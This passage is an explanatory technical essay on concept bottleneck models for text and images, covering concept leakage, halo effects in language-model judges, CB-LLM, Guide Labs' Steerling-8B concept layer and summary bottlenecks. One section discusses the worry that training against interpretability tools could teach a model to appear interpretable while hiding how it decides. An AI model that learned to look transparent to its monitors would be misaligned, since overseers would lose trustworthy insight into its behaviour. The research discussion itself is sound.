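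The model is right about 90% of the reviews, but among the 20 silent reviews, where the true answer is always "no", its answers perfectly separate one star from five. That is a full bit of leakage in a hard yes-or-no score. The language model didn't need access to any ratings to produce this leakage, because tone predicts ratings. An encoder trained only on human concept labels could learn the same pattern, since angry reviews do complain about the service more often.

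Leakage can get worse with more concepts. Suppose ten concept scores all depend on tone, but each turns positive at a different level of enthusiasm. The number of positive scores then measures tone on an eleven-point scale, and a linear label predictor with equal weights can use that number directly. The explanation would list food, service, noise and seven other concepts, although the prediction depended only on tone. Rounding each score separately doesn't prevent this.

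Psychologists call this the halo effect, meaning that an overall impression influences judgements of separate attributes. There is good evidence that language models show it. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 rated summaries on four attributes, including coherence, within one answer. Its scores for different attributes had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. Changing the order of the attributes also changed the scores, so earlier answers were influencing later ones.

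In a text bottleneck, putting several questions into one prompt saves money but can let one answer affect the next. Asking them separately should prevent this, although each answer can still depend on the tone of the review.

More recent figures are less dramatic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models grade essays on several traits and measured the correlations between trait scores that remained after adjusting statistically for each essay's overall quality. The average was 0.264, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers calibrated the human scores alone, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when they calibrated people and models together. Because the human figures depend so heavily on the calibration method, it's hard to say whether the models were worse than people, and the paper warns against comparing halo figures across studies.

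A halo can also come from outside knowledge. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers had language models judge business models and added a sentence naming a person who backed the one being judged. Famous backers shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. A review that mentions a celebrated chef might get a better score for noise in the same way.

None of these experiments used a concept bottleneck, so they establish the risk but don't measure how large it is in such models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that would carry over easily. A model judges one attribute, then judges it again after praise or criticism of an unrelated attribute is added. CEBaB's edited restaurant reviews already provide suitable pairs. If an edit changes the lobster from excellent to terrible and the service score also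 falls, that score depends on more than what the review says about service.

### Tests with random words and a model's own answers

Another check is to give a model concepts unrelated to the task. If its accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, it should do no better than guessing. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that image bottlenecks trained on random words still do far better than chance, even when the label predictor uses few concepts.

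The same would probably happen with text scores based on embeddings. The similarity between a review and the word "bicycle" varies with everything in the review, and 476 such similarities are 476 different weighted sums of an embedding that has only several hundred numbers. Together they may preserve much of the embedding's content, whatever the words are. A language model asked whether the review mentions a bicycle would answer "no" nearly every time, which leaks almost nothing. This is another reason to prefer questions to similarity scores when the cost allows it.

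In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark in which models sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. They wrote the sorting rule themselves, so they know the true concepts and how those concepts determine the type. They measured leakage for four architectures: the standard bottleneck; CEM, which represents each concept by an embedding; ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution; and ECBM, which trains concept detection and label prediction together.

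| Model | Task leakage (CTL) | Inter-concept leakage (ICL) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The figures come from a single training run, so the gap between CEM and ProbCBM may not mean much. ECBM, in the last row, has an almost perfect leakage score only because it predicts the type from the image instead of from its concepts. A model can therefore get an excellent leakage score by bypassing the bottleneck.

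The researchers also tested whether predictions rely on leakage. They replaced a model's scores with its own answers, so that a score of 0.62 for "has antennae" became "present", which removed the decimals without changing any answer. For the standard model with the true concepts, accuracy didn't change. For a label-free model with concepts written by a language model, accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points on the robots in question, the same drop as when the researchers supplied the correct answers. With concepts labelled by CLIP, it fell by 11.3 points with the model's own answers and 14.7 with the correct ones.

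Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that models with automated concepts rely on leakage. Some of the accuracy loss may occur because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as a score of 0.55 for a body part that is hard to see. But if the label predictor used the concepts for what they mean, it's hard to explain why correct answers would lower accuracy as much as the model's own rounded answers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports similar evidence from tests in which supplying the true concepts raised the accuracy of three kinds of image model but sharply lowered that of a label-free one.

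All of these results are from images. The robot benchmark can also produce written descriptions, including some that leave out a body part, so researchers could test whether a text model predicts the missing part from the rest.

### Penalising everything beyond the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the way these models are defined. The concept loss requires only that the concept be predictable from its unit, so the unit can carry other information too. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

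The usual concept loss leaves room for leakage when a concept unit passes its logit to the label predictor. For a review that does complain about the service, a logit of 5 gives a concept loss of about 0.007 and a logit of 8 gives about 0.0003. The two losses are nearly the same, but the label predictor receives inputs three units apart and can use that difference in any way that helps it predict the label.

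Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a second requirement: it should be possible to predict the unit's value from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the method sets a target of 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds to the loss a penalty proportional to

$$\big(f_j(x) - g(c_j)\big)^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the value that the encoder computes from the text and $g(c_j)$ is the target. Logits of 5 and 8 now incur penalties of 4 and 25, so the model has a strong reason to give all service complaints the same value. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. If two kinds of complaint still differ slightly, say 2.9 and 3.1, someone who saw the noisy value could tell them apart only 54% of the time.

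This also makes interventions less arbitrary, because "present" has a fixed value that the label predictor received as input throughout training. Koh and colleagues had to pick a percentile of the training scores to stand for "present".

The penalty compares each unit with the concept labels, so it is only as good as those labels. If a language model labelled the reviews by their tone, a unit can match the labels perfectly and still carry the tone. The method therefore suits datasets with human concept labels, such as CEBaB, better than datasets labelled entirely by a model. The penalty also removes real differences of degree, much as rounding does.

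### Whether some leakage is benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues for controlling leakage rather than eliminating it. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, and a model without leakage can't use any information they omit. Without a concept for scales, for example, a reptile classifier must either have poor accuracy or use information from outside its concepts, and people rarely accept poor accuracy.

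He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split what the model passes on into a part for the named concepts and a remainder, $R$. Sufficiency requires

$$I(y; R \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c),$$

so that the remainder contains everything relevant that the concepts omit. Localisation requires that what a concept says about the label sits in that concept's own part, which is the part that an intervention changes. In the restaurant model, which has no concept for the bill, a complaint about the bill would belong in the remainder and the service score would contain only service.

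Localisation is hard to enforce directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the label prediction the model makes when all its concept scores are set to their true values. This trains the label predictor to use the true concepts as much as it can, and the encoder to put into the remainder only the information those concepts don't supply. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. He suggests that localisation follows because it is the simplest solution for a network to learn, a hypothesis with some experimental support.

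His main test uses photographs of birds, not text. He kept only 22 of the concepts and gave one model 500 unnamed units alongside them, a large side channel that he counts as a form of leakage:

| | With 500 unnamed units | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Quality of concept scores (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

He then listed the five largest weights for each species in both models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two concepts-only models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0. So the leaky model was far more accurate, but it predicted the concepts equally well and ranked them in much the same way.

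This is good evidence that a side channel needn't distort how a model uses its concepts, but weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate, because the top five weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute in total. Those units must contribute a lot here, since the concepts-only model is 25.7 points less accurate. Roughly a third of the leaky model's correct answers seem to depend on them.

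Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The second claim doesn't hold for a model like the restaurant one.

When that model predicts 3.0 stars for a diner who was furious about the bill, the three scores completely explain the prediction, but not the diner's own rating, which the model got wrong. The choice is therefore whether to accept a partial explanation in exchange for a better prediction.

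A partial explanation is useful if the extra information has its own side channel, but not if it leaks into the named concept scores. Suppose the model lowers its prediction to 2.0 stars because of the bill. With a separate side channel and a linear label predictor, the explanation might be food +1.2, service −0.8, atmosphere −0.4 and "other" −1.0. The reader doesn't learn what "other" is, but can see that it mattered more than the service. If the information leaks through the service score instead, the explanation becomes food +1.2, service −1.8 and atmosphere −0.4. The prediction is still 2.0 stars and the explanation looks complete, but it wrongly attributes the effect of the bill to the service.

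Correcting a concept score can make predictions worse even when leakage is well-behaved. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly does.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the case for leakage is strongest when a language model or similar system supplies the concepts, because such sets are always incomplete. For text, though, a missing concept is often easy to add. A language model can score every review for "complains about the bill" in an afternoon, whereas bird experts would have to label thousands of photographs again. A side channel could also help someone find the missing concept, starting with the reviews that have the largest "other" contribution.

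## Concept bottlenecks inside text generators

A restaurant review classifier that misses complaints about the bill needs one more concept. A text generator would need far more concepts, because it repeatedly predicts the next word instead of predicting a single label. At each step, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and words with higher logits are more likely to come next.

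Suppose a generator has to continue "The striker ran onto the pass and", but its last layer receives only the fact that the text is about sport. That fact was also true one word earlier, so the logits would be the same at both points, and the output would be sports vocabulary in random order. To choose a verb after "and", the model would also need concepts for grammar, tense and who is doing what. To complete a half-finished name, it would need concepts for which letters come next, and nobody can list all the concepts a generator needs in advance.

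Designers therefore add a side channel of unnamed units, which lets the model write fluently but also lets it bypass the named concepts. In a text about sport, for example, the model should give the word "goal" a high logit. The training loss is the same whether that logit comes from a unit named "sport" or from unnamed units that also encode the topic. The "sport" unit can therefore detect sport perfectly yet have no effect on the generated text.

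### Pushing concepts out of the unnamed layer

The generating version of CB-LLM starts from Llama 3, which turns the text so far into a list of internal numbers. Two layers read that list side by side, one with a unit for each concept and the other with unnamed units. A linear layer combines both into logits. To keep the unnamed layer from taking over, Sun and colleagues add a small linear classifier that tries to guess the concept from the unnamed units, and they train everything together on the loss

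$$L = L_c + L_t + \lambda R(W) + L_d + L_e.$$

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| $L_c$, concept loss | Named units that match the text's concept label |
| $L_t$, token loss | Correct prediction of the next word |
| $\lambda R(W)$, elastic-net penalty | Few and small weights from the named units to the vocabulary |
| $L_d$, detection loss | A classifier that guesses the concept correctly from the unnamed units |
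| $L_e$, negative entropy | Unnamed units that leave this classifier undecided |

If the classifier gives concept $k$ the probability $p_k$, the last term is $L_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$. With two concepts, a confident guess of 0.9 and 0.1 gives −0.33, while an even split gives −0.69, the lowest possible value. This is called adversarial training because the classifier keeps learning to find concept information while the unnamed layer keeps learning to remove it. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

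The formula suggests that a model without the adversary would tend to bypass its concepts. The elastic-net penalty applies only to weights from the named units, so raising the logit of "goal" through the unnamed layer incurs a smaller penalty.

A linear classifier is a sensible adversary because the output layer is also linear. If no linear classifier can beat guessing, a condition that real training only approximates, the unnamed units have the same average values for every concept. They then add the same amount, on average, to the logit of "goal" in business news and sports news, so any average preference for sports words must come from the named unit.

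### Detecting a concept and using it

Sun and colleagues used the datasets' own class labels as concepts, so the models have between 2 and 14 named units. An AG News model has units for world, sport, business and technology news, but none for narrower topics. To test control, they set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, had the model write 100 tokens (words or word fragments) without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the topic. Steerability is the share of texts that matched the chosen concept.

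They also measured perplexity, which shows how well another language model predicts the text. A perplexity of 13 means that, on average, the other model was as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely words.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steerability, with adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Steerability, without | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
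| Concept detection, with adversary | 96.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Concept detection, without | 96.8% | 98.3% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Perplexity, with adversary | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, without | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity, black-box model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

On DBpedia, the model without the adversary detected the right concept 99.3% of the time, but setting a unit produced the matching topic in only 21% of texts. Checking detection alone would have missed this problem. Adding the adversary raised steerability to 76% and left detection almost unchanged.

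The named units had some influence even without the adversary. Steerability was 0.52 on AG News, about twice the chance rate, and 0.21 on DBpedia, about three times the chance rate. Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversary as close to random, which is fair for SST2, where guessing would give 0.50. A value of 100 is probably far higher than ordinary text produces, so the test is better evidence that a unit can control the topic than that it normally does so.

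On Yelp, perplexity is about twice the black-box model's, or roughly one extra bit of surprise per token. Most of the increase remains without the adversary, so other parts of the design must cause most of it. On SST2, however, the adversary itself doubled perplexity. Sun and colleagues note that broken sentences can push perplexity to around 500, so these differences don't necessarily mean bad grammar. The writing could be worse or just less predictable, since perplexity doesn't separate the two.

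The comparison also has no steerability score for the black-box model, even though users can steer an ordinary chatbot with a prompt, such as a request for a sports story. Without that score, it is hard to judge how much control the named units add.

Sun and colleagues then built a chatbot with four named units, two that detect whether a request is benign or harmful and two that make the reply benign or toxic. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and setting the reply units produced the intended kind of reply 91% of the time. These units could make a chatbot safer, but they also let whoever controls them ask for toxic replies.

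### A library of 33,732 concepts

Fourteen class labels are far too few to describe general writing. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model trained with a concept layer from the start. It fills in blanks within blocks of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, but its concept layer would also work in an ordinary language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by Guide Labs staff, describes the model. Guide Labs made all the measurements of Steerling-8B given here.

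The named concepts come from a process that has little in common with asking ChatGPT for a list:

1. **Tag passages.** Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each of 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Group the tags.** A clustering method sorted them into 80,000 groups by similarity. Mistral rated how well each group held together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000.
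3. **Name and merge.** Mistral named the remaining groups, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Another 126 labels cover tone, demographic references and alignment.
4. **Label everything.** A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

This approach starts from text rather than a guess about what a text might contain, which should avoid irrelevant concepts like "Engaging podcasts". The final labels fit only loosely, though. Mistral rated them 2.94 on average, on a scale where 2 means weakly present and 3 means moderately present. Mistral also wrote the original tags, so it isn't an independent judge, but people rated small samples of the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did.

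People could usually make sense of the concepts. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each concept, and they found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and none in 17%. Raters who didn't know where the names came from then scored names for 34 concepts. They gave the library's names 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. These results are good evidence that Mistral names word lists well, but they don't test whether the finished model's score for a concept measures that concept.

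### An exact sum for each word

Just before its output layer, Steerling-8B has a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer computes a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each known concept, meaning one from the library, and a score $u_j$ for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels during training. Every concept also has a direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers, written $K_i$ or $U_j$. The hidden state then splits into three parts:

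$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\hat k} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\hat u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

The last part, $\varepsilon$, is the residual. The output layer is linear, so if $W_y$ is its list of weights for word $y$, the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

With invented numbers, the logit for "goal" might work out like this:

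| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.9 × 2.0 | 1.8 |
| News report (known) | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All unknown concepts | | 3.0 |
| Residual | | 1.0 |
| Logit for "goal" | | 6.0 |

Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact, which follows from defining the residual as whatever is left of $h$. Random scores on 33,732 random directions would give an equally exact sum if the residual were defined the same way. The breakdown is informative only if the residual is small and the scores match the concepts they are named after.

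An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only $\hat k + \hat u$ to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through the scores of named or unnamed concepts. The 2026 report restores the residual because models trained without it lost too much capability in small-scale tests.

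Guide Labs' release post *Steerling-8B* (2026) nevertheless reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both findings can be right, since training without a residual may hurt a model more than removing it afterward. Such benchmarks also mostly involve choosing among a few given answers, which may depend less on the residual than generating text does.

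### Training the split

Nothing in the formula makes the model use its concepts, so training adds three losses to the ordinary one for predicting words:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}.$$

The concept loss compares scores with labels. The labels apply to whole passages, while the scores apply to single tokens, so the model first computes the probability that a concept occurs at least once:

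$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

If "football" scores 0.1 on each of 20 tokens, the passage scores 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. A passage can count as being about football even though no single token scores highly, so token scores are harder to interpret than passage scores.

The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, trains the unknown concepts to cover what the labelled ones leave out, so that little remains for the residual. The independence loss, $L_{\text{indep}}$, penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts. It has a similar purpose to CB-LLM's adversary, but it compares the two parts with each other instead of testing whether a classifier can recover the label.

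Early in training, Guide Labs also replaced the model's known-concept scores with the correct labels, to keep the output layer from learning to use extra information in the scores. It gradually reduced this to half the time and later to zero. Later in training, it switched off the residual at random 30% of the time and limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, few enough to list.

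### How much passes through the concepts

Guide Labs tracked four measures through pretraining, a shorter second phase called mid-training, and instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests:

| | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
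| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between concept names and the words they raise (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Concept contribution is the share of a logit's total size that comes from the concept layer:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

The residual therefore accounts for 10.7% of the logit after instruction tuning, and the concept layer for almost nine-tenths. But the concept layer's share counts known and unknown concepts together, so we can't tell from it how much of the logit passes through concepts from the library. In the "goal" example, the share is (2 + 3)/6, or 83%, and it would still be 83% if the known concepts added nothing and the unknown ones added 5.

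The measure also uses only one word's logit at a time, so a concept gets credit even if it raises every candidate's logit equally. When the model completes "17 × 24 =", for example, a concept called "arithmetic" could add 3 to the logit of every number without favouring 408 over 418.

The low concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model predicts concepts well, because nearly all concepts are absent from any given passage. In tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

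A better measure is the AUC of 96.2% that Guide Labs reports for detecting known concepts. This is the probability that a case where the concept is present scores higher than one where it is absent; guessing would give 50%. But the list of concepts is so long that, if the same rate held within a single passage, about 1,300 absent concepts would outscore a typical concept that was present.

The independence loss got much worse during instruction tuning, so the version that people would talk to has the most overlap between known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in dialogue because a reply can differ so much from the request before it. This overlap distorts the explanation in the same way that duplicate concepts do.

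### Naming the unknown concepts

Guide Labs names an unknown concept after training by looking at which words its direction raises most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and typing errors. A generator needs regularities like these, but a library of topics would leave them out.

On a combined measure of coherence, most unknown concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30 and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear and useful. The examples are good evidence that unknown concepts aren't just noise.

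However, the names only describe how a concept affects the output, not what activates it. A concept that makes "colour" and "favourite" more likely might respond to a British author, a British topic or an earlier British spelling. Explaining why the model produced "colour" would also require knowing what activated the concept.

### Cost and scale

Madsen and colleagues argue that making a model interpretable reduces its performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with the model's size. To test this, they trained small models with and without the concept layer and fitted curves of their error against computing power. The concept layer shifted the curves only slightly. All four measures from the table above improved with scale. For Steerling-8B, two kinds of curve predicted concept contributions of 91.5% and 84.4%, and the actual figure after mid-training was 87.6%.

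The overhead should shrink in larger models, partly because the concept library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

The report describes this evidence as covering three orders of magnitude of computing power, apparently including Steerling-8B. The small models with concepts used between $10^{19}$ and $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them, and it has no matching model without a concept layer. The claim of a fixed penalty is therefore well supported for small models but is an extrapolation for large ones.

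Comparisons with other companies' models can't fill that gap, because the models differ in many ways. These are average benchmark scores, and every peer in the base-model comparison used two to 16 times as much computing power:

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | – |
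| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues put the base-model gap at about 10%. For the five peer models with scores in both columns, Steerling-8B is 10% below the average before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. The columns use different benchmarks, so the gap may not have widened by quite that much. All of these peers are old by the standards of late 2026.

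The concept layer may cause little of this gap. Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many words during pretraining, which hurt the model's knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected part of the damage. A second model trained on the same data with the same mistakes, but without a concept layer, would show how much of the gap the layer causes.

### Steering had to be trained

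The 2026 report controls the text by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers before the concept layer. The formula suggests an easy alternative, which is to raise the concept's score. Because the three parts always add up to $h$, the added direction reaches the output even if the score doesn't change, in which case it passes through the unknown concepts or the residual.

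After pretraining, the score stayed near zero for about a third of the concepts, no matter how strongly Guide Labs pushed. The model had never encountered such pushes in training, so its concept layer hadn't learned to respond to them.

During mid-training, Guide Labs included four short phases of steering training. In these phases, it added a concept's direction and used two losses: one rewarded a high score for that concept, and the other rewarded words typical of it. A language model then rated texts for 72 randomly chosen concepts from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept was present and on how well the text read. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either is low.

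| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained model, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained model, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text read much worse. Even with the additional training, steering's combined score only matched that of prompting on the weaker pretrained model. Prompting is still the better method for ordinary requests. Steering may be more useful where prompts work poorly, such as keeping a subject out of every reply, but this test covered only adding concepts.

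Training a model to respond to steering also makes steering weaker evidence about the explanation. If the model learns to write about football whenever someone adds the football direction, a successful test shows that it learned this response, but the football score may play a smaller part when the model writes about football without steering.

### What the last layer leaves out

The exact sum starts at the hidden state, after the rest of the network has run. If Steerling-8B answers "17 × 24 =" with 408, the breakdown can list the concepts that raised "408", but it can't show how earlier layers did the multiplication. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "inherently interpretable" is limited to particular questions about attribution, and they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

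This limits what a user can do with an explanation. Suppose the model gives bad medical advice and the breakdown attributes it to "cardiology" and "clinical tone". Those concepts would probably appear for good advice as well. They describe what the answer is about, so they don't show the user how the model arrived at the error.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that training on concept labels is an example of "the most forbidden technique", a nickname for training a model against the same tool people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to look interpretable while the listed concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

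The design partly addresses this. Each concept contributes one term to the sum that produces the logit, so removing that term while leaving the others alone changes the logit by exactly the term's value. The labels also describe the text, so training doesn't reward the model for appearing harmless by giving "violence" a low score in a violent passage. This makes the training much less dangerous than punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it.

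The objection is stronger for what the scores mean. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can leak, for example if a concept named "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Replacing predicted scores with the correct labels discourages this during training, but by the end of training the model uses only its own scores. None of the four measures directly tests for this hidden information. The task-leakage score could, if someone applied it to the model's known concepts with the next word as the label.

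## Summaries written by a language model as the bottleneck

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts but still needs unnamed ones for whatever its library leaves out. A summary bottleneck replaces the concept list with a short text about the input, so no list has to be complete. One language model, the summary encoder, reads the input and writes this text. A second model, the summary decoder, makes the prediction from the text alone.

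For the restaurant review, the summary might be "liked the pasta, long wait, cold room". If the diner had also complained about the bill, the encoder could have added "thought the bill was absurd", even if nobody had considered bills when building the system. A summary can also keep related facts together, whereas separate scores record each one on its own. For example, "waited an hour for a late friend" shows that the staff didn't cause the wait, and "freezing room, as hoped", in a review of an ice hotel, shows that the guest wanted the cold.

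The drawback is that summaries have no fixed weights to compare across cases, unlike the concepts in the linear restaurant model. A summary decoder is usually a large language model, so "cold room" might lower one restaurant's predicted rating by a star and leave another's unchanged. The only way to find out is to change the summary and run the decoder again. Omissions are also harder to interpret. A fixed concept set gives every review a score for noise, but a summary may leave noise out because the diner didn't mention it or because the encoder had no room for it.

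### Earlier systems that explained first and predicted second

Like the concept bottleneck, this design was first used for images. *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018) replaced pictures with generated descriptions and used only these to search a collection and assign labels. *Seeing in Words* (2023) trained a vision model whose internal features were words. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) reports that a language bottleneck can beat image classifiers such as ResNet and Vision Transformer, although people generally expected such models to be less accurate because a description leaves out most of a picture.

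*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) trains a captioning model and a classifier together. The captioning model writes a sentence about the image, and the classifier predicts the label from that sentence. Training minimises the label loss plus a penalty for explanations that differ from what the original captioning model would have written. Without the penalty, the explanations became unreadable. For a photograph of a lynx, the model wrote "when" over and over. Accuracy on ImageNet was still 66.6%, compared with 67.8% for the version with readable explanations.

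The classifier could predict accurately even when the explanation was nonsense because, by default, it also receives numbers computed directly from the image. When it received only the text, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.8% to 18.3%. In another test, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced the explanations of bird photographs with random words, and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 44.4%. They take this as evidence that predictions depend largely on the explanation. The drop supports this, but 44.4% is still far above chance for 200 species, and all of that accuracy must have come from the image.

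With LLaVA, a larger and better captioning model, the classifier reached 73.7% on ImageNet from the text alone, nearly matching the 74.4% it reached with the image as well. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only text for classification. The system writes several captions for each image, and a text classifier averages its predictions over them. It reached 73.9% on ImageNet and 76.9% on birds, compared with 83.7% and 86.7% for the most accurate concept bottlenecks in the paper's comparison, which do use image features.

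Before classification, a program replaces any class name or broader category in a caption with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A summary bottleneck for reviews needs a similar rule. If the encoder can write "a scathing one-star review", the summary restates the label and, like a concept called "overall quality", does not explain the prediction.

Cagliyan and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the overview that weights provide. They delete a phrase $w$ from a caption $s$ and measure how far the classifier's score for the correct class, $z_y$, falls:

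$$\Delta(w) = \max\{0,\ z_y(s) - z_y(s \text{ without } w)\}.$$

They then group phrases with similar meanings and add up the drops to get a ranked list of phrases for each class. For restaurant reviews, the list might rank rude staff above noise for one-star predictions. Such a list summarizes the model less well than a set of weights, because the effect of deleting a phrase depends on the rest of the text. The formula also ignores phrases that count against the class, and the lists come only from images the model classified correctly, so they do little to explain its mistakes.

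### A summary of what a pupil knows

*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a summary to predict which questions a pupil will answer correctly. The encoder reads the pupil's past answers, $X$, and writes a summary of what the pupil knows, $S = f_\theta(X)$. The decoder reads the summary and a new question $q$, and estimates the probability that the pupil will get it right, $g_\phi(q, S)$.

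Unlike a caption, which has to support only one label, a summary of a pupil's knowledge has to support predictions about questions that nobody has asked yet. The method assumes that this knowledge stays the same throughout, so Berthon and van der Schaar used only single sessions of real data, with pauses of at most a few minutes between answers.

Their main test used 2,000 simulated pupils doing arithmetic. Each pupil had mastered some of the four basic operations and might have misconceptions, such as forgetting to carry or failing every multiplication that involves a 7. A program generated the answers from these skills and misconceptions, so each pupil's true state of knowledge was available as a short text, and the researchers could test the decoder separately from the encoder.

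GPT-4o predicted the answers with 98% accuracy when given the true state as its summary, but with about 80% accuracy when it had to write the summary itself from 50 answers. Most of the difficulty is therefore in writing the summary. GPT-4o also helped more as the encoder, which writes the summary, than as the decoder. Accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-4o as the encoder and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the decoder, and 66.6% with the roles reversed.

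One simulated pupil, number 1474, has mastered everything except division, but also fails any operation that involves a 6, forgets to carry in addition and fails with negative numbers. A conventional model estimated the pupil's mastery of each skill as 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. These estimates don't show why addition and subtraction are only middling.

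A trained summary encoder wrote that the pupil excels at addition and multiplication, is weak at subtraction, especially with negative results, and consistently gets division wrong. It added that multiplying by 6 or 7 seems to be a particular difficulty. Berthon and van der Schaar present this as a case where the summary captures what the numbers miss. It does identify the trouble with negative numbers and comes close on the 6, but it also contains errors, which become visible with a few invented questions:

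| Question | The pupil's answer, from the true state | Likely prediction from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 − 9 | wrong (negative result) | wrong |
| 8 ÷ 2 | wrong (division) | wrong |
| 6 × 4 | wrong (involves a 6) | wrong |
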